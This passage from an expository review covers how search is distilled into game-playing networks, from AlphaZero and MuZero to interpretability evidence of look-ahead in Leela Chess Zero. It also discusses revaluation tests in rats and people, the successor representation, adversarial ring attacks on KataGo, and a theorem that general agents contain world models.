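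*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero uses much more computation on each position, and its network helps it choose which positions to examine.

Because each round depends on earlier ones, the network can also keep underrating a good move. If it gives the move almost no probability, the search seldom visits it, and the next training target for that move is low too. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search so that it can try every move. Even so, a search with perfect rules can miss a simple win, as happened in the five-heap Nim experiment.

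### MuZero learns the model as well

AlphaZero's rules stay fixed because programmers wrote them into the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed them from its successor, MuZero, and trained three functions together. A *representation function* turns the observed board into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward. A *prediction function* turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value. MuZero searches much as AlphaZero does, but uses the dynamics function in place of the rules.

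To train, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds the next five moves through the dynamics function. After each move, it compares its predictions with the search's visit counts at that point, the result of the game and any rewards. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of these quantities. It doesn't have to match the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

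In the counter game, MuZero could predict the winner and the right move after any sequence of legal moves using a hidden state that recorded only the remainder when the number of counters is divided by 4. But that state would be the same for 10 counters as for 14, so nobody could tell from it how long the game might last. MuZero's actual model doesn't have to match the real game fully either. It receives the list of legal moves only for the current position, and deeper in the tree the search can try illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. By training on real games, the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in them, and it also learns to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

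MuZero still has a world model and an inference procedure that uses it, but the two are no longer independent. The dynamics function learns from targets that the search produced using an earlier version of that function. The joint training of an encoder and a decoder, described earlier, raised the same difficulty. The model is fixed only after training stops, so the fixed-model reading doesn't apply during training.

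MuZero's learned model can be very accurate. In Go, searching with it worked as well as searching with the exact rules, even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. On Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

Without search, MuZero uses only its representation and prediction functions, not its dynamics function. Its raw policy therefore does not use the explicit world model, and neither does AlphaZero's. But training shaped MuZero's hidden state to support predictions five moves ahead, so it may well contain information about later positions that the raw policy can use. If that information met the read-out criterion, it would give the fixed-model reading some support.

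### Strength with and without search

AlphaGo Zero was much stronger when it searched during play. Silver and colleagues rated the final program at 5,185 Elo and its raw network, which always played its most probable move, at 3,055. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, although such an extreme extrapolation isn't reliable. The raw network was still strong, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion in 2015, which searched using 176 graphics processors.

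Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the benefit of search depends on the game. In Go, MuZero gained a lot from longer searches throughout training. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, search also beat the raw policy throughout, but by much less. Across all the Atari games, MuZero did well even when it chose its moves directly from the policy network, and they suggest that this network had internalised the benefits of search. These games may instead need little planning, and it's hard to tell the two explanations apart. Search was still valuable during training. When they replaced MuZero's training in Ms. Pacman with a standard method that uses no search, the system learned more slowly and its final score was much lower.

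Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, distilled search without AlphaZero's training loop. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million human chess games, then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the 15 billion scores. To play, their agent runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted score. The agent doesn't look at any replies, but it still needs code outside the network to apply the rules and list the legal moves.

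The agent can't just be a lookup table of its training positions, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. In fast online games, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues used the 2299 rating to set the scale for their own tournament between chess programs, where Stockfish scored 2711 with the same settings it had used as the teacher.

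The paper offers several reasons for the large difference between the agent's ratings against humans and against programs. Humans often resign lost positions, but programs play on, which gives the agent a chance to spoil its win. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. The agent also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs probably punish more severely.

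The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. The table also includes AlphaGo Zero, whose ratings come from a different game and scale, so ratings can only be compared within a row.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
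| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

A value network can't choose a move by itself. The program has to use the rules to generate the position after each legal move and then compare the positions' values. Both chess programs have a higher rating when they play this way than when they use the policy network alone. This small use of the rules may not explain the whole improvement, since the value output could also be more accurate than the policy output.

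The agent's trouble with winning positions shows how the training target limits what distillation can pass on. Stockfish distinguishes a forced mate in three moves from one in five, but Ruoss and colleagues converted both to a 100% chance of winning. A network trained on these numbers isn't taught to prefer the shorter mate, so it can switch from one winning plan to another and never finish the game. To prevent this, they used Stockfish to choose among the agent's top five moves whenever all five were almost certain to win, which means the "searchless" agent relied on search in those positions.

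### Beyond imitating the search

These results date from 2017 to 2024. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started with a newer network, the Chessformer released by Leela Chess Zero, which they consider the strongest searchless chess network. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) say that they aimed for playing strength, whereas Ruoss and colleagues aimed to distil a search algorithm. Still, the released network also learned its move probabilities from visit counts.

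Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one because of two mismatches, one of which concerns the training target. A sacrifice may win only if the player finds six accurate moves afterwards. A program that searches will probably find them, so it should give the sacrifice most of its visits. A network playing without search might go wrong on the third move, so it might do better with a safe alternative. Visit counts also show which moves were worth searching, which isn't quite the same as which move to play.

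The other mismatch is that the training positions came from games played with search. The raw network plays worse and reaches positions that the searching player would have avoided, so its training prepared it less well for them. Anthony and colleagues had reduced this problem in Hex by having the expert analyse positions from the apprentice's own games.

To address both mismatches, Miłosz and colleagues had the network play against itself with no search and trained it on how those games went. They added a penalty proportional to KL(*P*‖*y*), where *P* is the original network's policy and *y* is the new one. This is the same divergence that Grill and colleagues found in AlphaZero's search, and it discourages the new network from giving very low probability to moves that had high probability under the original. For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy directly on puzzle solutions.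 Both kinds of training took 2,000 steps.

| Measure | Original | After self-play | After puzzle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 puzzles solved | 93.85% | 94.87% | 96.80% |
| Hardest puzzles solved | 60.01% | 62.67% | 67.95% |
| Mate-in-four puzzles solved | 77.16% | 81.38% | not reported |
| Elo relative to the original | 0 | +11.7 ± 8.3 | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

Self-play clearly improved the network's tactics but only slightly improved its playing strength. In 1,000 games against the original, the new network won 385, drew 267 and lost 348. Reversing the order of *P* and *y* in the penalty worked about as well for strength. Each result comes from a single training run. Puzzle training raised puzzle scores the most but ruined the network's play. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch in positions, since the puzzles came from a fixed collection rather than the network's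 own games. A raw network's puzzle score is therefore a poor guide to how well it plays whole games.

The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the 231,739 puzzle positions. In 71% of these mistakes, it ranked the correct move second. Self-play corrected 29% of these near misses, but none of the positions where the original network had given the correct move a probability below 0.05. This doesn't prove that the network had no information about those moves, because this kind of training only reinforces moves that the network tries, and it would hardly ever have tried them.

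Ranking the right move second doesn't show that the network had evaluated the position as won, either. In the positions that self-play later corrected, its value output was typically about 0.02, or roughly even chances. However, in five of the six corrected puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues examined closely, the original network's value output already favoured the position after the winning move over the position after the move it had played. A program that used the rules to generate those two positions and ran the network on each would have chosen correctly between them without further training.

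## What has been found inside chess networks trained on search

Two raw networks could play the same move for different reasons. One might compute what happens after the move, while the other might only match the position to similar ones where such a move was good. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside the networks and alter what they find.

Much of this work uses one Leela Chess Zero network, a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million weights. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues chose it for *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) because it plays well without search. The Leela developers had trained it on the results of searches guided by an earlier network, so it is a clear case of distilled search.

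### How the network handles a position

The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, which every layer updates. The final score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Researchers can therefore examine what the network has stored at h4, for example, after layer 10.

Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, and each weight sets how much information passes from one square to another.

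The network's input encodes, for each square, which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move, and ordinary code removes illegal moves from its output. So if the network contains the geometry of chess moves, it didn't have to infer all of it from the moves the search selected.

### Four tools

*Activation patching* tests whether the network's choice of move depends on information stored in a particular place. Researchers make a small change to a position, such as removing a pawn, so that the best move becomes a bad one. They run the network on both versions. They then rerun it on the original, replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed version. If the best move loses probability, that square's activations in that layer held information the choice depended on. The usual measure is the fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p*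 is the move's probability. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

*Ablation* removes part of a network's computation instead of replacing it. If researchers set one of an attention head's 4,096 entries to zero, one square can no longer receive information from one other square through that head.

A *probe* is a small function that researchers train to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's activations. Since the probe might compute most of the prediction itself, they also train one on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the two probes' accuracy.

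An accurate probe doesn't prove that a system looks ahead. In the counter game, the remainder player leaves 8 from a pile of 10 and always leaves 4 on its next turn. A probe could learn to predict the 4 from the 8, even though the player never works out its next turn in advance.

The *logit lens* shows which move the network would rank highest if it stopped early. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) explains that researchers pass the activations from a middle layer directly to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers.

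### Traces of the player's next move

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is White's *follow-up*, and h4 is the follow-up square. The researchers looked for signs that the network had already represented the follow-up when it chose the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any in which a much weaker network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only those in which Leela gave every one of the solver's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, the opponent answered the first move by moving to the same square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results therefore concern positions where look-ahead is unusually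 likely, and the researchers don't claim that the network uses it everywhere.

For patching, they chose changes to the position that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. In layer 10, patching the follow-up square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. In later layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, which suggests that information had moved there from the follow-up square.

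One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry some of this information. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the single attention entry that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square. The network has about 1.5 million such entries, yet zeroing this one lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so this can't be the only route.

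The square h4 might matter because a learned pattern for this kind of attack includes it, without the network representing a later position, since the rook can already reach h4 once the lines open. Another experiment by Jenner and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They found that 78 of 360 heads have weights that closely match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. For each puzzle, they took the heads for the piece that makes the follow-up move and blocked the information those heads carry from the follow-up square to every square except the one the piece moves from.

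If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, the network can still represent after the cut that the rook can get there, but not what it would attack from there. In 60% of puzzles with longer lines, the cut reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Cutting the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. Since the rook isn't on h4 yet, the blocked information seems to concern a position that hasn't arisen.

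A probe predicted the square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. High accuracy was possible in principle because the puzzles have one clear line and Leela solves them all, but the probe could reach it only if the later move was easy to read from the network's activations.

Later moves can be read from the network's activations, and damaging the places that hold them changes the move it chooses. These results are strong evidence against the network being only a table of reactions, like the table player in the counter game.

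The heads that follow piece moves meet part of the read-out criterion, since an observer can recognise how a rook moves in them and the output depends on them. But the rules of chess also include checks, castling, promotion and the conditions for winning. These experiments don't show that the network stores all these rules in a form usable for other questions, such as how many legal replies Black has or how to play for a different goal. They also follow only one line of play, so they can't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

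### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer lines in the same network. Cruz counts both players' moves, so the third, fifth and seventh moves are the second, third and fourth moves of the player who moves first in the line.

The fifth move's square often affected the choice of the first, but this depended heavily on the position. The effect was strong in puzzles where the opponent had just captured the piece that made the follow-up. It almost disappeared when the fifth move instead captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is about as far as the network can look ahead.

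The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carried information back from later moves. It responded to similar patterns of captures whether they came early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism at different depths. But the head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in that layer mattered more when it didn't. For some kinds of position, no single head had much effect.

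Cruz also looked for signs that the network represents alternative lines. The test required puzzles where Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, each with its own clear continuation. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the follow-up square of one line, the first move of the other line often became more probable. This shouldn't happen if the network represented only its most probable line.

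This doesn't necessarily show that the network compares where the two lines lead, because move probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening one move automatically strengthens the others. The network could process the lines separately and give each first move a score, with the scores affecting each other only when they are converted to probabilities. Consistent with this, Cruz found that the layer-12 head carried information back along each line without mixing the two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports parallel reasoning in Leela and relates it to the design of the network's output stage.

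AlphaZero's search, by contrast, uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine next. Scoring a few lines in parallel could still be a useful substitute, and it would fit the 15-layer limit much better than searching several hundred positions. But it would be a different inference procedure from the teacher's, and it's unclear how much of the teacher's world model it would need.

### Solutions that disappear

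Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified many cases in which Leela found a winning line but didn't play its first move. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to read a full set of move probabilities after every layer. When they played the layers' policies against each other, layer 10 was rated 1,082 Elo, the second-to-last layer 1,670, and the complete network 2,268.

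In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook for a pawn on g4. The network's preference for this move rose, stayed high for most of the layers and then fell sharply. Sandmann and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 13 is the second-to-last.

| Move | Input | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (wins) | 0.4% | 71.7% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
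| Rook to f1 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a *forgotten puzzle* if the correct move is the network's top choice after some earlier layer but not in the output. Using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so in the forgotten puzzles it could continue the winning line but failed to start it.

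A middle layer might have reached the correct answer by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions in the forgotten set begin with one. In one mate in two, the winning queen sacrifice, which is also a capture, already had 63% probability after the first layer, which can hardly be the result of much look-ahead. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, 85.9% passed their test for look-ahead, meaning that patching the follow-up square had a larger effect than 95% of patches on random squares. A probe decoded the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

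They also tested whether the middle-layer answers depended on look-ahead, using puzzles that passed this test and in which the correct move ranked first in layer 13. Cutting the layer-12 entry that Jenner and colleagues had studied removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in that head. When they cut both the layer-12 entry and the corresponding entry in a layer-13 head, the figure was 44.4%. They treat these numbers as lower bounds because information can take other routes. Even so, the correct move still ranked first in more than half of the puzzles, and in some of them a simple bias toward captures and checks may have been enough to keep it there.

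The network probably did not learn to avoid these moves from its training targets, although visit counts are an imperfect target for a player without search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network gave that move a median probability of only 15.9%. Training on the search results would therefore have corrected the network on almost all of these positions. They most likely never came up in training, so the network had to generalise from other positions and, in these cases, did so badly.

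Sandmann and colleagues also used ordinary code to play the correct move and, separately, the move the network had preferred, then ran the network on both resulting positions. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher.

Before anyone moves, the value output doesn't indicate a win either, so the network's two outputs don't contradict each other about the same position.

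| Average over puzzles | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning, before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Estimated chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Share of search visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |

In the rook example, the network's estimate jumps from 4.5% to 97.9% after the sacrifice is played. The network can thus recognise most of these wins one move later, but something outside it must apply the rules of chess to produce that position. Before the move, its estimate is close to an average over the moves it is likely to play. Sandmann and colleagues calculated that average for the forgotten puzzles and got 23.0%, close to the 21.6% in the table.

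The researchers suspected that a preference for safe play was overriding the solutions. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure the preference, they used an old version of Stockfish with handwritten formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. The network's early and middle layers tended to favour moves that increased its own threats, while its late layers gave more weight to reducing the opponent's threats.

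To test whether this shift caused the errors, they used *steering*, adding a change to the activations at layer 13 that was calculated to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With steering, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the method's settings. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved without steering. Random changes of the same kind helped much less.

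Steering probably did more than uncover answers the network had already found, because in the general set it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had never ranked first after any layer. Almost all the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards aggressive play might help. Sandmann and colleagues found that steering with concepts more closely tied to such moves did tend to work somewhat better, but reducing concern about the opponent's threats worked better than this tendency predicted. A preference for safety therefore seems to be a cause of the errors, though perhaps not the only one. The final layer still helps overall, since the network plays much worse without it.

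The forgotten puzzles show that the network's choice of move depends on general preferences as well as information from look-ahead about a winning line, and that the preferences can outweigh that information. In an AlphaZero-style search, these preferences matter less as results come in. With a budget of 800 positions, Leela's search played the correct first move in 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles. The network has only one pass, so whichever preference is strongest in the last layer decides the move.

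### Look-ahead or many specialised rules

On a rival account, a network like this contains a great many specialised rules, or *heuristics*, and no general procedure for looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, an attack by a knight on two pieces at once. A network could learn to recognise the shape of a fork on the board and play it because forks are often good, without working out that the knight will capture one of the pieces next.

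Sandmann and colleagues cite a precedent in language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that these models can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general method. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, one heuristic might supply the last digit, 8, and another might place the answer a little above 400. Together they could produce 408 without long multiplication.

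Heuristics could explain much of the evidence from chess. A rule for sacrificing a knight near the king when a rook can reach the open file would involve the rook's landing square. Disrupting the network's activations at that square would weaken the rule, and a probe could often predict the follow-up because the pattern nearly determines it. The differences Cruz found between kinds of position also suggest specialised parts, especially the separate heads for lines that end in checkmate and lines that don't.

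Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, found features in another Leela network that appear to track rook threats and the safety of pieces. Heuristics would use this kind of information, but a search program's evaluation could use it too. Poupart also picked the examples by hand. A simple classifier that used all the features did only slightly better than chance at distinguishing positions on good lines from positions on worse ones.

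Simple rules explain the evidence for look-ahead less well than complicated ones do. Jenner and colleagues chose changes to the position that a weaker network hardly responded to, which should exclude the most obvious patterns. They also found that the attention heads for a particular piece affect the choice of move through a square the piece doesn't yet occupy. These results, and the reuse of one head for the third, fifth and seventh moves, make some kind of general look-ahead likely in the selected puzzles. Cruz still doesn't think the evidence can distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

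The heuristic and look-ahead accounts also overlap. A rule for finding what a rook attacks from any square is a heuristic if the network applies it only to the rook's current square, but one step of look-ahead if the network also applies it to squares the rook might reach. The network may well combine a few such general steps with thousands of narrower rules.

Most of the interventions so far damage or remove information, which would impair the network whether it looks ahead or relies on heuristics. Replacing one later move with another would be more informative. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, researchers could try to overwrite the representation of the rook's move to h4 with a rook move to a harmless square. If the network looks ahead, its later layers should compute what the rook attacks from the new square, and the network should become less likely to choose the sacrifice as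 a result. There is no particular reason to expect a collection of heuristics to respond correctly to moves that never occurred together in training.

Errors could also help distinguish look-ahead from heuristics. Look-ahead should get worse as the line gets longer, even in familiar kinds of position, while heuristics should fail on unfamiliar patterns, even when the line is short. Many of the forgotten puzzles combine a very short line with an unfamiliar pattern, because they are mates in two that require sacrifices that are rarely good in ordinary games.

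Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. Suppose knights moved three squares and one to the side, instead of two and one. If the network looks ahead with its knight heads, researchers might be able to adapt it by changing those heads and the matching part of the input. If it relied instead on thousands of rules of thumb about forks and sacrifices, each with the old knight's move built in, they would have to find and change each one.

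## What happens when the goal, the rules or the positions change

Cruz's proposal to change how knights move and see how the network performs is a revaluation test. Psychologists have run similar tests on rats since about 1930. When a rat runs straight through a maze to its food, its route doesn't show whether it knows the layout or has only learned which way to turn at each junction.

### Rats, mazes and levers

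In an experiment by Tolman and Honzik (1930), one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding food, and made many wrong turns. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end of the maze. By the following day these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the beginning. They had apparently learned the layout while they wandered, before they had any use for it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

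*Outcome devaluation* makes a familiar reward worse. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they let the rats eat the pellets and gave them a drug that made them ill. When they returned the lever, pressing it delivered no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new about what it produced. The rats still pressed less. They must have combined what they had learned separately about the lever producing these pellets and the pellets being bad.

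Adams found that rats press less for a devalued reward after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Psychologists call this continued pressing a habit, but extensive training doesn't always produce one. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just been given some.

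An animal can perform one response out of habit and still have learned something about the food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing the lever for devalued food but went to the food tray less often. An experimenter who recorded only lever presses would have concluded that the devaluation had failed.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that animals have two systems for choosing actions. One plans by using a model of what each action leads to and searching forward for good outcomes. The other stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards. The stored value of pressing the lever contains no information about pellets, so it stays high until the rat presses again and experiences the result. Daw and colleagues suggested that the system with the less uncertain estimates controls behavior. Early in training that is the planning system, because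 it makes better use of limited experience. Later the stored values become reliable enough to take over, since a long forward search still introduces errors.

AlphaZero's search resembles the planner, and the raw network resembles the store of values because it answers without searching. But a network can store much more than one number per action, including useful information that is more than a single value but less than a full model.

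### Storing where a path leads

Dayan (1993) described one of them, the *successor representation*. For every pair of states, it stores how often the learner can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let *r* be the list of rewards in each state, *T* the table of transition probabilities under the learner's current policy, and γ a discount factor below 1. The values of the states are then

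*V* = *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*r* = *Mr*.

*I* is the identity matrix, and *M* is the successor representation. A learner that stores *M* separately from *r* can compute the new values with one multiplication when the rewards change. But *M* has *T* built into it, just as the clinic's fixed circuit had the prior built into it.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task for people that separates the two kinds of change. Participants first learn two sequences, say A → B → C with a reward of 10 at the end and X → Y → Z with a reward of 1. They then see only the later parts, starting from B and Y. In one condition, the rewards are swapped. In the other, the rewards stay with C and Z, but B now leads to Z and Y leads to C. Finally, participants choose between A and X, which they have not revisited. The right answer is now X in both conditions.

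With γ = 0.9, the successor representation predicts 0.81 discounted visits to C from A, so A starts with a value of 8.1 and X with 0.81. When the rewards swap, these values swap too. When the paths swap, the learner updates its entries for B and Y, but its entry for A still predicts visits to C, so it still values A at 8.1.

| What the learner stores | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the paths swap |
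|---|---|---|
| A value for each starting point | A, wrong | A, wrong |
| Successor representation and rewards | X, right | A, wrong |
| Single steps and rewards, for planning | X, right | X, right |

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people fall between the last two rows. They adapted to both changes, but better to new rewards than to new paths. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this result as evidence that people's choices partly depend on a successor representation. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of a planner that stores every step but learns rewards three times as fast as transitions. Such a planner would probably also adapt better to new rewards, so it is another possible explanation for the result.

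The successor representation keeps part of a model. It stores where the old policy leads but not the individual steps, so a learner using it can adapt to a new goal and still fail when the rules change. It may also mislead the learner if the new goal calls for very different behaviour, because *M* describes only the old policy. A distilled network could similarly keep enough of the old model to pass some revaluation tests but not others.

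### Chess with other rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to explore nine variants of chess, including one without castling. They trained it from scratch for each variant. This suited their aim of finding out how each game plays when both sides are strong, but we can't learn from their results whether a network trained on ordinary chess could have adapted.

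Variants also differ in how much a network must adapt to them. AlphaZero's input already records whether each player may still castle, so a game with castling switched off from the first move can be given to the network as ordinary chess with an unusual opening position. Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, also mainly changes the positions. But if stalemate counts as a win, the goal changes, and the input has no place to record it. If pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, the transitions change.

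If an engineer edited the code for pawn moves to make this last change, a program that searches would generate the right positions, but its network would still evaluate them as positions in ordinary chess. A raw network would receive only a longer list of legal moves. As in the counter game, a fair test of either needs positions where the best move under the old rules differs from the best move under the new ones. The networks that Tomašev and colleagues trained for the variants could supply the best moves under the new rules.

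### Go positions that defeat strong programs

Go offers better evidence about unfamiliar positions. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, an open-source program that trains much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

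Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's raw network by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and KataGo was behind at that point under the scoring rules it had trained with. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, presumably because a search that tries a pass soon reaches the end of the game, where the game's code counts the score.

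The second attack was much harder to stop. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, who can easily learn to avoid the trap.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks that had been trained against such attacks. A visit in the table is one simulation of KataGo's tree search. The adversaries in the last four rows were newly trained against those opponents.

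| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
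| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The results at 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is clear. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. Wang and colleagues' original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a network trained on these positions, even though the network used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which each defender learned to beat the adversaries it had met. They could still train a new adversary to beat the last defender, using rings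 that look much like the old ones to a human.

One explanation was that KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points, had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that the cause is self-play training, where a program meets only opponents with the same blind spots.

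They also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally recapture, but here a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though the attack worked less well against longer searches. Ignorance of the rule can't fully explain the mistake, since giving up the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the rule hadn't applied.

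### Correct rules, wrong conclusions

Search doesn't correct these errors, even though its code applies the exact rules of Go, including captures. As in AlphaZero, each line of play ends with the network's value estimate, which still predicts a win if the capture is a few moves further on.

With 200 legal moves per turn, ten million visits are enough to try every possibility only three moves ahead, which takes 8 million positions. To go deeper, the search must leave out most moves, and the network's policy guides that choice. If the network fails to detect that its ring is in danger, its policy is unlikely to favour the moves that would expose or remove the danger. More visits help, but the search still relies on the network that made the mistake.

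The ring attacks are therefore poor evidence for the new-model reading. Losing a ring doesn't show that a raw network lacks the rules, because the complete program has them and usually loses the ring too. Expert iteration can also preserve such an error, just as it can keep a good move underrated, especially since self-play seldom produces these positions.

The adversarial training results are stronger evidence against the idea that KataGo's network has a general grasp of capture. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger doesn't need separate lessons for a longer ring or one with fewer stones inside, but the defended networks seemed to. The training seems to have taught them individual cases rather than corrected a general rule, although training against many more kinds of ring might eventually produce a general understanding.

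### A theorem about agents with many goals

Tests like these can only cover the changes that somebody thinks of. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead proved that an agent which copes with enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other;
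- the probability of each transition doesn't change over time, and there are at least two actions;
- the agent takes a goal as part of its input and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal;
- for every goal made of up to *n* sub-goals, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

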